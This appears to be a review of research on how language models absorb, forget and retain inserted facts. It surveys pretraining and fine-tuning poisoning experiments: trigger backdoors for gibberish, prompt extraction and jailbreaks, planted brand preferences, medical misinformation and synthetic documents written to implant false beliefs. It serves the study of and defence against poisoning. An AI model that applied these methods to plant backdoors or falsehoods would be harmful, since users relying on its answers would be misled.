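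The new text was 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each model trained on 40 of them once, on another 40 ten times with identical wording, and on the last 40 ten times with a different paraphrase each time. The repetitions were 100 steps apart. A step is one update of the weights, here on a batch of about 4 million tokens, so each inserted passage was a tiny part of its batch. After 1,000 steps, the researchers continued with 1,500 steps of ordinary text to measure how much the models forgot. They ran the experiment on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

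Each passage had 15 test sentences with the last few words missing. Five repeated a sentence from the passage exactly, five paraphrased one, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. The researchers tracked ℓ, the log-probability of the missing words, and defined two quantities:

effectivity = ℓ(peak after an exposure) − ℓ(just before that exposure)

retainability after t steps = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

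The peak is the highest value of ℓ within 50 steps of an exposure, a window used because the training algorithm spreads the effect of a batch over several updates. Effectivity measures how much one exposure adds, and retainability measures what fraction of the total gain remains later. Suppose ℓ is −10 before the first exposure, −7 at the peak after the tenth, and −8.5 some time later. The model has then kept 1.5 of the 3 units it gained, so retainability is 0.5.

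The probability of the missing words rose with every exposure, then fell until the next one. The gain was largest for exact sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest when the model had to combine information. The first exposure added more than any later one. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. A model that has trained on over a trillion tokens therefore learns a new claim about as readily as it did near the start, at least when nothing in its earlier training data contradicts the claim.

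Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did on all three kinds of test sentence. But the gains from copies faded faster, so the two groups had similar levels 1,000 steps after the insertions ended. By then, paraphrasing had almost closed the gap between exact and reworded test sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting as a power law, but they fitted a straight line of retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps. The decay constant is the slope of that line. The published numbers are consistent with each other if the logarithm is to base 10. A constant of 0.25 would then mean that the model loses 25 percentage points of its original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold, so forgetting is fast at first and then keeps slowing. These are the constants at the 500-billion-token checkpoint.

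| Test sentence | 7B, copies | 7B, paraphrases | 1B, copies | 1B, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The larger model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than copied ones, but at this checkpoint the smaller model did not. Varied wording therefore tended to slow forgetting in this experiment, but not always. There is much stronger evidence that varied wording helps models use facts than that it helps models retain them.

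### The learnability threshold

If a gain fades completely before the next exposure, gains don't build up. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures at which gains still build up, and they estimate it by extending the fitted line until retainability reaches zero. For the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, retainability for copied passages and paraphrased test sentences would reach zero after about 95 billion tokens, or 23,000 steps.

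With a decay constant of 0.25, the share of the gain left after t steps is roughly

0.25 × log₁₀(23,000 / t)

When a claim appears every 1,000 steps, 34% of the gain in its probability from one exposure remains at the next, so the probability can climb. At intervals of 10,000 steps, only 9% remains. At 30,000 steps the formula gives a value below zero, meaning that none of the gain remains, so a thousand exposures at this spacing would leave the claim no more probable than one exposure would.

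In the knuckle example, the threshold would favour the more common version. If the pages were spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set, one of the 5,000 false pages would appear every 3 billion tokens and one of the 12 corrections every 1.25 trillion. The effect of the false pages would accumulate, while the effect of each correction would fade before the next one appeared. The model could then favour the false claim by more than the ratio of false pages to corrections, which is the ratio it would reproduce if it only matched frequencies.

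This calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The researchers observed forgetting over about 6 billion tokens, roughly a fifteenth of the estimated threshold. If the curve later flattened out instead of continuing along the line, it would never reach zero; a true power law, for instance, only approaches it. The threshold for a given claim also depends on how the model is trained. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimate fell from 95 billion tokens to about 3 billion. They also expect it to vary with the number of related facts in the data and with conflicts between older and newer information. The rest of the medical text on the web might supply such related facts for the corrections on knuckles.

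The Hubble models provide a partial check over a longer stretch of training. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting texts during only part of the run. When all the insertions fell in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorisation of them after training on another 75 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues estimated that a model of that size would forget exact copies after 40 billion tokens if they were inserted at the middle checkpoint, and after 60 billion if they were inserted at the late one. The two studies therefore agree, although their training settings differ. When all the insertions fell in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

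Wei and colleagues also found that models memorized text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. They recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. This works for a password that occurs once, because the larger corpus contains no more copies of it, but a crawl that collects five times as many pages will probably collect about five times as many copies of a popular misconception.

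*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts from training text to model, found that models learn and forget facts throughout pretraining, and that a fact's frequency alone does not determine whether a model learns or forgets it. Besides frequency and spacing, the timing of a fact's first appearance and the way the text refers to the people or things involved may also matter.

### When repetition damages the model

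Too many copies of the same text can harm a model's performance on other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, usually with 90% unique text and 10% from a small subset repeated many times. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset, for example repeating 1% of the total 10 times or 0.01% 1,000 times. They then measured the loss on unrelated text that was not in the training data.

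The damage was greatest between these extremes. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, performing about as well as a model half its size. A large subset with few repeats is hard to memorise, and memorising a tiny one takes little of the model's capacity. The model can memorise a subset of intermediate size, but doing so uses capacity it would otherwise use to learn general patterns.

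Rough figures from Hernandez and colleagues show why training would favour this exchange. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2, while perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. If memorising the repeated tenth makes the larger model as weak as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so it is an improvement on the training objective even though the model has become much worse at unfamiliar text.

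Repeated data did the most damage to models' ability to copy from the prompt. Models normally learn to copy using induction heads, pairs of components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, a method that works on any text. Once "Harry Potter" has appeared, for example, induction heads help the model continue "Harry" with "Potter". The researchers tested copying with a paragraph from the first Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times in the prompt. When repeated text made up only 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repeats, models copied as badly as ordinary models up to three times smaller, while their general performance matched that of models at most 15% smaller. Memorising the repeated passages had also weakened the induction heads themselves.

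Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more recent architecture and with training lengths matched to model size. They again found that an intermediate number of repeats did the most harm, typically raising the loss by about 3% compared with no repetition. Even small reductions in loss take a lot of computation late in training. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, performed only as well as a model trained on unique text with two-thirds of the computation. They estimated this from a curve fitted to six models, so they consider it less reliable than the finding that harm peaks at an intermediate number of repeats.

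The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to about 155 in the largest. Larger models might therefore be harmed most by fewer repeats of a larger body of text. But the fitted formula drops below a single repeat at around 60 billion parameters, so it cannot predict the damage in today's largest models. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found the same peak in a linear regression with duplicated data points, so the effect probably does not depend on the details of language models.

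Repeated text made up at least 3% of the training of all these models, and usually 10%. A single misconception or campaign would make up a far smaller share. Wei and colleagues' insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and they found no loss of general ability. A claim can therefore become well established in a model without lowering the benchmark scores that developers watch.

Repetition can even reduce recall of the repeated material. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters went through 100 passes of continued pretraining on the same documents. Its recall of the facts in them peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, although its measured ability to predict text never got worse. This is another case of a model fitting the text without retaining the facts, though the experiment updated only a small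 set of added weights, which may have contributed to the collapse.

Hernandez and colleagues also took a model from the most harmful setting, with 90% repeated data, and trained it further on Python code. It soon forgot the repeated passages, but it took several billion tokens to catch up on code with a model pretrained on unique text.

### Recall without a rival

The governments of Mars and the 100,000 invented people are poor models of a contested claim because no other page in the training data gave a different prime minister or a different birthday. Chang and colleagues also measured only the probability of the inserted answer and did not check whether the model would write it.

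A false answer can become much more probable without changing the answer a model gives. Suppose the false answer to a question starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the correct one with 60%. If ten exposures raise the log-probability of the false answer by 3, its probability rises about 20-fold, to 1 in 500. By the measures in these experiments, the model has clearly learned the claim, yet the correct answer is still 300 times as likely. If the question were about an invented person, the same gain might be enough to make the inserted answer the most likely one.

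Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, inserted a randomly chosen sentence from each pair, and checked whether the model gave the inserted version a higher probability. This measures a preference that comes from exposure, but because both sentences make the same claim, it does not show which of two conflicting claims a model would choose.

The Hubble models were also tested on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns. Many of its sentences have a twin that is almost identical, except that a changed word makes the other noun correct. After training on one sentence with its correct answer, the models did worse on the twin than on sentences they had never seen. The memorised answer seems to have carried over to a sentence where it was wrong. This effect was a by-product of the experiment's design,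 and it was found on a single benchmark of word puzzles, where the model had only the sentence itself to go on. Still, repetition made a model more likely to give a wrong answer in this case.

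## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change a model's behavior. In a poisoning experiment, researchers train a model on a corpus that includes their own false or harmful text and compare it with a model trained without that text. Unlike the insertion studies, some of these experiments plant claims that contradict facts stated on ordinary web pages, and test the models after post-training.

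Many poisoning studies plant a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Their results may not apply to false claims, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. That claim needs no trigger, since it can affect anyone who asks about knuckles. It also competes with pages that deny it, whereas a backdoor usually has no competing text.

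### Four attacks at 0.1% of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the total, or 100 million tokens. They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

- denial of service, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish
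- context extraction, in which a trigger makes it repeat its prompt, which may be confidential
- jailbreaking, in which a trigger makes it comply with harmful requests
- belief manipulation, which has no trigger and makes the model favour one product over another or give a false answer to a factual comparison

The models were then post-trained on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, all the attacks except jailbreaking still had a measurable effect. Some models produced gibberish every time the prompt contained the denial-of-service trigger. Models poisoned for jailbreaking gave unsafe answers about as often as unpoisoned models did, although the trigger often made their text incoherent.

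To test belief manipulation, the researchers wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison had 40 questions for training and another 10 for testing. The test compared the probabilities of two sentences, one favouring the planted answer and the other favouring its rival. The two were typically identical except that the names were swapped, so length gave neither much advantage. After post-training, the poisoned models preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One model with 7 billion parameters wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both states.

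This is direct evidence that repeated text can make an assistant favour a falsehood that ordinary pages contradict, but it took a great deal of repetition. If a dialogue averaged 50 tokens and the budget was split equally among all 100 comparisons, each planted answer appeared about 20,000 times, in only 40 versions. The models' knowledge of the truth was also weak. They trained for only 5% as long as the original OLMo models, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained one. The researchers also did not count how often the corpus gave the correct answers, so the result cannot be expressed as a ratio of false to true statements.

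Zhang and colleagues also report that the effects of a denial-of-service attack persisted when poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the data. They tested no other attack at a rate below 0.1%.

### 250 documents at every model size

Larger models are usually trained on more data, so poisoning a fixed share of it requires a very large amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents with a denial-of-service backdoor, and the team trained three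 models for each combination of model size and document count.

They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used would have meant about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

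The two studies agree more closely in token counts than in these percentages. Zhang and colleagues reduced the amount of denial-of-service text in tenfold steps and found a clear effect down to 1 million tokens, but not at 100,000. The attack by Souly and colleagues worked with 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden the effect of diluting the poisoned documents with clean text. To separate these effects, the researchers also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of data. With model size fixed, the number of poisoned documents still determined the attack's success, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

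The result also held for a different backdoor. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added examples in which a trigger switched the text from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples the model saw largely determined how often the trigger worked. When many of these examples fell in the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because it has to update its weights on poisoned examples several times in succession.

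In their fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in small open models, reports that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen its effect.

Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly, and after at least 1,700 more steps the trigger still worked, though less often. In one run its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the forgetting curves for inserted facts. The speed of the decline depended on how the poisoned data had been spread across batches, even though in each case the trigger worked almost every time when clean training began.

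Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour was far more effective. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the trigger almost stopped working. The denial-of-service backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' study survived post-training that did not directly teach the opposite behaviour. A backdoor's durability may therefore depend on whether later training addresses the behaviour it causes.

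### Why the number does not carry over to a contested claim

A frequency-matching model gives a false claim with probability F/(T + F), which helps explain why a backdoor might need a near-constant number of documents. For a backdoor, F is the number of documents in which gibberish follows the trigger, and T is the number in which ordinary text follows it. The trigger occurs nowhere else, so T is zero and a frequency-matching model would produce gibberish after the trigger 100% of the time, however many unrelated documents the corpus contains. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

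A false claim that correct pages contradict is different, because the number of correct pages grows with the corpus. Suppose a crawl contains 250 pages with a false claim and 100 with the correct one. A model that matches these frequencies would give the false claim a probability of 71%. If the crawl were 20 times as large, it would contain about 2,000 correct pages, and with the same 250 false pages the probability would fall to 11%. Keeping it at 71% would require 5,000 false pages.

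Souly and colleagues tested only behaviours that depend on a trigger and did not measure whether models came to favour one claim over a rival, so their result does not show that 250 web pages are enough to make a chatbot believe a falsehood. They describe the behaviours they tested as a narrow subset of backdoors and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

Even for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant in much larger corpora. The largest model's training data contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart on average. That gap is within the range of Chang and colleagues' estimates of the learnability threshold, so the model might forget each document before it is trained on the next.

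Whether other text contradicts a false claim probably matters more than whether the claim is tied to a trigger. There may be no text on the web that contradicts a false claim about an obscure company, which would make that claim much more like a backdoor than like the knuckle claim. No pretraining experiment seems to have tested this directly by varying the number of true pages while keeping the number of false ones fixed. However, preferences that most of the web doesn't mention provide some evidence.

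### Brand preferences without a trigger

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, repeated the belief-manipulation test with three pairs of brands: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote the poison as 40 short texts promoting one brand. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the total. On 20 other texts for each pair, models trained without poison had almost no preference, choosing the promoted brand 52 to 55% of the time.

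The number of poisoned tokens is each model's training length multiplied by the poisoned share. In the table, "shift" means the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size, and "post-training" means supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size (parameters) | Share of training text | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
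| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 28 million | 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |

Before post-training, the shift follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. About 260,000 to 284,000 tokens moved the small model by 9.5 points and the larger one by 11.1, although the share was ten times lower in the larger model's data. So a preference without a trigger can also depend mainly on the count, as expected when few other pages take a side. However, a larger model may also learn more from each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the count.

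The effect levelled off at about 20 points. Increasing the poison tenfold, from 2.8 million to 28 million tokens, added only three points in the 709-million-parameter model. The poisoned models still chose the promoted brand in fewer than three-quarters of the tests, despite training on the same 40 texts many thousands of times.

Post-training removed more of the preference in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shifts in the larger models are too small to compare with confidence, since the 709-million-parameter model moved less at the highest rate than at the middle one.

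These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted beliefs survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Too little repetition cannot explain the difference, because the largest model in the brand study was trained on about 52 million tokens promoting a single brand, while Zhang and colleagues used about 1 million tokens for each comparison. Different post-training data may explain some of the difference, but nobody has yet run both kinds of post-training on the same poisoned models.

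### Medical misinformation among medical facts

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Such a dataset also contains ordinary medical text, so the study came closer to the case of a false claim among true ones.

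According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data (one token in 100,000) increased harmful completions by 4.8% when the researchers used adversarial prompts. Clinicians judged whether the generated passages were harmful without knowing which model had written them. Judging generated passages is closer to real use than comparing two token probabilities.

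The increase does not mean that the models usually gave the false claims as answers. Even a modest increase could matter in medicine, where one piece of bad advice may hurt someone. But the figures do not include how many true statements the training data contained for each false one, so they cannot be used to determine the ratio at which a model becomes more likely to repeat a medical falsehood than its correction.

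The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, which contain few questions on any particular falsehood. To measure the loss of general quality, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the pretraining text than attack studies do. They found that perplexity on clean text rose approximately as a power of the corrupted share. Because this loss depends on the proportion of bad text, while a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, a backdoor in a large enough corpus can work even when the loss of general quality is too small to notice.

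Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar blind spot when they continued pretraining existing models on false statements. One version of a model learned false capitals for several countries, and another learned the true ones from otherwise identical text. Both versions scored about four points below the original model on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, and the 0.31-point gap between them was well within the margin of error. A developer looking at the score would notice that the extra training had done some harm, but not that the capitals were wrong.

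Searching a model's answers for the exact falsehood can also miss some of its effect. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that claimed more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact charged 24 people with lighting fires deliberately. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the posts' figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

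### False statements beside true ones

The experiments with capitals are also the closest available test of how models handle competing evidence, although they used continued pretraining rather than pretraining from scratch. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models (0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters) on 1,000 statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100% of cases.

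The models had probably seen the true capitals far more than 1,000 times in their original pretraining, so the result would have been the opposite if the overall ratio of false to true statements had determined it. The false statements had the advantage of coming last, in a concentrated block that never gave the correct capitals. A web page that a model is trained on halfway through pretraining, with correct pages before and after it, does not have this advantage.

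The poisoned models often didn't apply the new preference in a task that depended on it. In a guessing game, a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to questions about whether the capital was among four named cities. With the poisoned models, the rule picked the false capital in 2.7 to 21.3% of games. But it also picked the true capital less often than with models trained on correct statements, because the poisoned models' mixed answers sometimes led it to pick one of the other six cities.

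In another version of the experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. A Qwen model still began its answer with the false capital for 121 of 165 prompts. After 2,048 more updates on text that did not mention the countries in question, it did so for 146. Clean text on other subjects did not remove the falsehood, and it had weakened the German backdoor only slowly. After training on the correct capitals, the model preferred the true answer in 98.8% of comparisons.

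When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, the rule found the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among the eight. It was right 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same correction but had never seen the false statements.

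## Experiments that train existing models on false documents

Pretraining a large model is expensive, so many researchers instead train a finished model further on documents that contradict something it already answers correctly. This lets them use larger models and test a single claim in much more detail. It also favors the falsehood, because the model sees it last, as in the experiments with false capitals.

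### Varying the share of false statements

Churina and colleagues tested how a model's preference depends on the proportion of false statements in its training text. They chose 52 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, and paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. Short texts stated one answer or the other in the style of a news report, an encyclopedia entry, an academic paper, a forum post or a social media caption. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on these texts for about 12,000 steps. The poison ratio, the share of training examples that state the false answer, was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0.

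At a ratio of 0.1, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9% of their replies. This rose to 27 to 33% at 0.5, where true and false statements were equally common, and to more than 55% at 0.9 and 1.0, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives a rate above 55% for the whole range of ratios from 0.5 to 1.0, which does not match the lower rate at 0.5.

Excluding the ambiguous replies makes it clearer how closely the models followed their training text. At a ratio of 0.1, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false, 64% correct and 28% ambiguous replies. Of the clear replies, 11% were false, almost the same as the share of false training examples. If about 30% of replies were also ambiguous at the higher ratios, false answers made up roughly 43% of the clear replies at 0.5 and about 80% at 0.9. These rough estimates are close to what a model would produce if it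 gave false answers as often as they appeared in its training examples. The correct answers seem to have kept only a small advantage from the original pretraining.

The training text in this experiment contained only statements about the tested questions, so a ratio of 0.1 means that 10% of the statements on a subject were false, not 10% of all web pages. The 5,000 pages on knuckles and their 12 corrections would have a ratio of about 0.998, although together they would be a tiny part of a web crawl. The false statements were also far more concentrated than on the web. At 1,024 tokens per step, the 52 questions shared about 12 million tokens, or about 236,000 each, with no unrelated text in between.

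The texts also resembled the test questions more than most web pages would. In one question, about the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, the correct answer is "puck" and the false one is "ball". A sample document in academic style repeats the question almost word for word before giving the false answer. Two other samples describe street hockey, which people often play with a ball, so the model may have partly learned about a different game.

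### Sudden flips and late layers

Churina and colleagues measured the models' internal preferences with ΔLL, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the false one. For the question about the fastest animal, they also reported this difference for the first token of each answer. Early in training it was +4.5, so "cheetah" was e⁴·⁵, or about 90, times as probable as "tiger". By a late checkpoint it was −11.5, so "tiger" was about 100,000 times as probable as "cheetah".

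Preferences often stayed the same for several checkpoints and then flipped. The researchers suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical level and then quickly takes over. But a smooth decline in ΔLL would also look sudden in a count of right and wrong preferences, because the count changes only when ΔLL passes zero. The regular checkpoints were also more than 1,000 steps apart, although the researchers added some around the first flips.

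The averages for the 3-billion-parameter model seem to change more gradually. When all the statements were false, the average first-token difference was +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 after 11,610. When half were false, it fell to about −0.6 halfway through training and −1.5 by the end. Individual answers may therefore flip suddenly even if learning has no threshold.

When the training data contained only false statements, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. The paper gives this as 100,000 tokens, but 1,000 steps at 1,024 tokens each is about a million tokens, or about 20,000 per question.

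The researchers used a "logit lens" to find where in the model the preference changed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model, and the lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. In the poisoned model, "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" until about layer 28. Across all 52 questions, the clear preference for false answers appeared between layers 25 and 36.

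Churina and colleagues infer that a poisoned model still retrieves the correct answer and then loses it in the late layers. However, the preference for correct answers in the middle layers averaged close to zero and varied widely between questions. In the model trained at a ratio of 0.1, the preference for correct answers was also strongest in the late layers. The late layers may simply be where this method can detect any answer, true or false.

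A second method, activation patching, changes the model's internal state instead of only reading it. The researchers took a clean model's activations at the end of a question, inserted them at one layer of the poisoned model and let the poisoned model continue from there. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best near the last layers, where the inserted activations already contain much of the clean model's finished answer. A successful patch therefore helps locate the difference between the two models but is weak evidence that the poisoned model still stores the truth.

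Training on a narrow set of texts probably caused most of the decline in commonsense reasoning that the paper attributes to the false statements. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, the poisoned 3-billion-parameter models scored 12 to 16 points below the original on average. A control model of the same size, trained on the same schedule but without false statements, lost 15 to 17 points by its later checkpoints. After long training, one model that had learned that Marseille was the capital of France answered a request for an explanation with a forum-style post asking for tips on a long weekend there.

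### Forty thousand documents for one claim

Slocum and colleagues planted one false claim at a time but tested it much more thoroughly. They used synthetic document finetuning, based on a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that market prices cluster around ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, the description includes an invented discoverer, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that improved its predictions. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them after a critique.

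For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens per claim. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on the mixture. The generated documents all supported the false version, so their poison ratio was effectively 1.0. The experiment can measure how firmly a model adopts a claim that the new text does not contradict, but not how many corrections would outweigh the false documents.

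The researchers planted 24 claims, which they divided into four groups by plausibility. Claims that contradicted basic world knowledge were the hardest to plant.

| Kind of claim | Example | Survived challenge | Probe could tell it from real knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
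| Event covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |

The results for events after the training data ended warrant some caution. The original model often already treated the false versions as plausible, because the researchers chose surprising true events. It also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, and the scores exclude these refusals.

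Most of the planted claims influenced answers to questions that did not mention them. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. The false law of gravity affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. All the planted documents were in English, but the models favoured the false claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

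By contrast, Churina and colleagues' models gave more ambiguous answers in Russian than in English. They were much smaller and had trained on shorter texts, which may explain the difference.

### Resistance to challenge and signs inside the model

The trained models also largely maintained the planted claims when challenged, except for some of the egregious ones. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had contained something false, its preference for the planted claims fell only slightly. In the four-turn debates, the trained models often produced counterarguments using details from the invented background.

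Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same or a stronger preference for the planted claims. None of these tests involved further training on other text.

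The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier of the models' activations, on ordinary true and false statements. It usually classified the false version of a planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. The researchers then ran a stricter test, looking for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each probe on a claim excluded from its training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

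A probe may detect a claim even if the model does not treat it as doubtful. Words that express surprise were much more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probes detected this difference.

Claims that were more plausible before training were generally easier to plant. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between claims. A false law of gravity was difficult to plant, which also fits Krestnikov's tentative finding that contradictions elsewhere in the data can weaken a falsehood.

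Less plausible claims also needed more text. A preference for the false version typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Models adopted the plausible claims just as well when they trained on fewer documents repeated more often, with the total amount of training unchanged. For one egregious claim, however, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000.

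The invented 5,000 pages on knuckles would fall within this range, but a pretraining run would scatter them through a huge amount of other text. The experiments also used a small set of added weights, and the researchers chose settings to make the models adopt the claims. The document counts therefore don't estimate how many web pages would have the same effect in pretraining.

### Trained and prompted beliefs

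Models give up a false claim more easily when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from training. Slocum and colleagues had another language model write 20 system prompts, or standing instructions, for each claim and used the most convincing one. The prompted models applied the false claims in practical tasks about as readily as the trained models did, but they often abandoned them when challenged.

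In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts. They preceded each document with a tag containing the fact it supported, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in such a tag as true. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have made them easier to adopt.

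For comparison, the researchers trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They tested both kinds of model by asking whether an answer was certain and claiming that authoritative sources contradicted it. The models trained on one fact kept to it most often, followed by the model that received it in a tag, and then by the original model with a false fact in its prompt.

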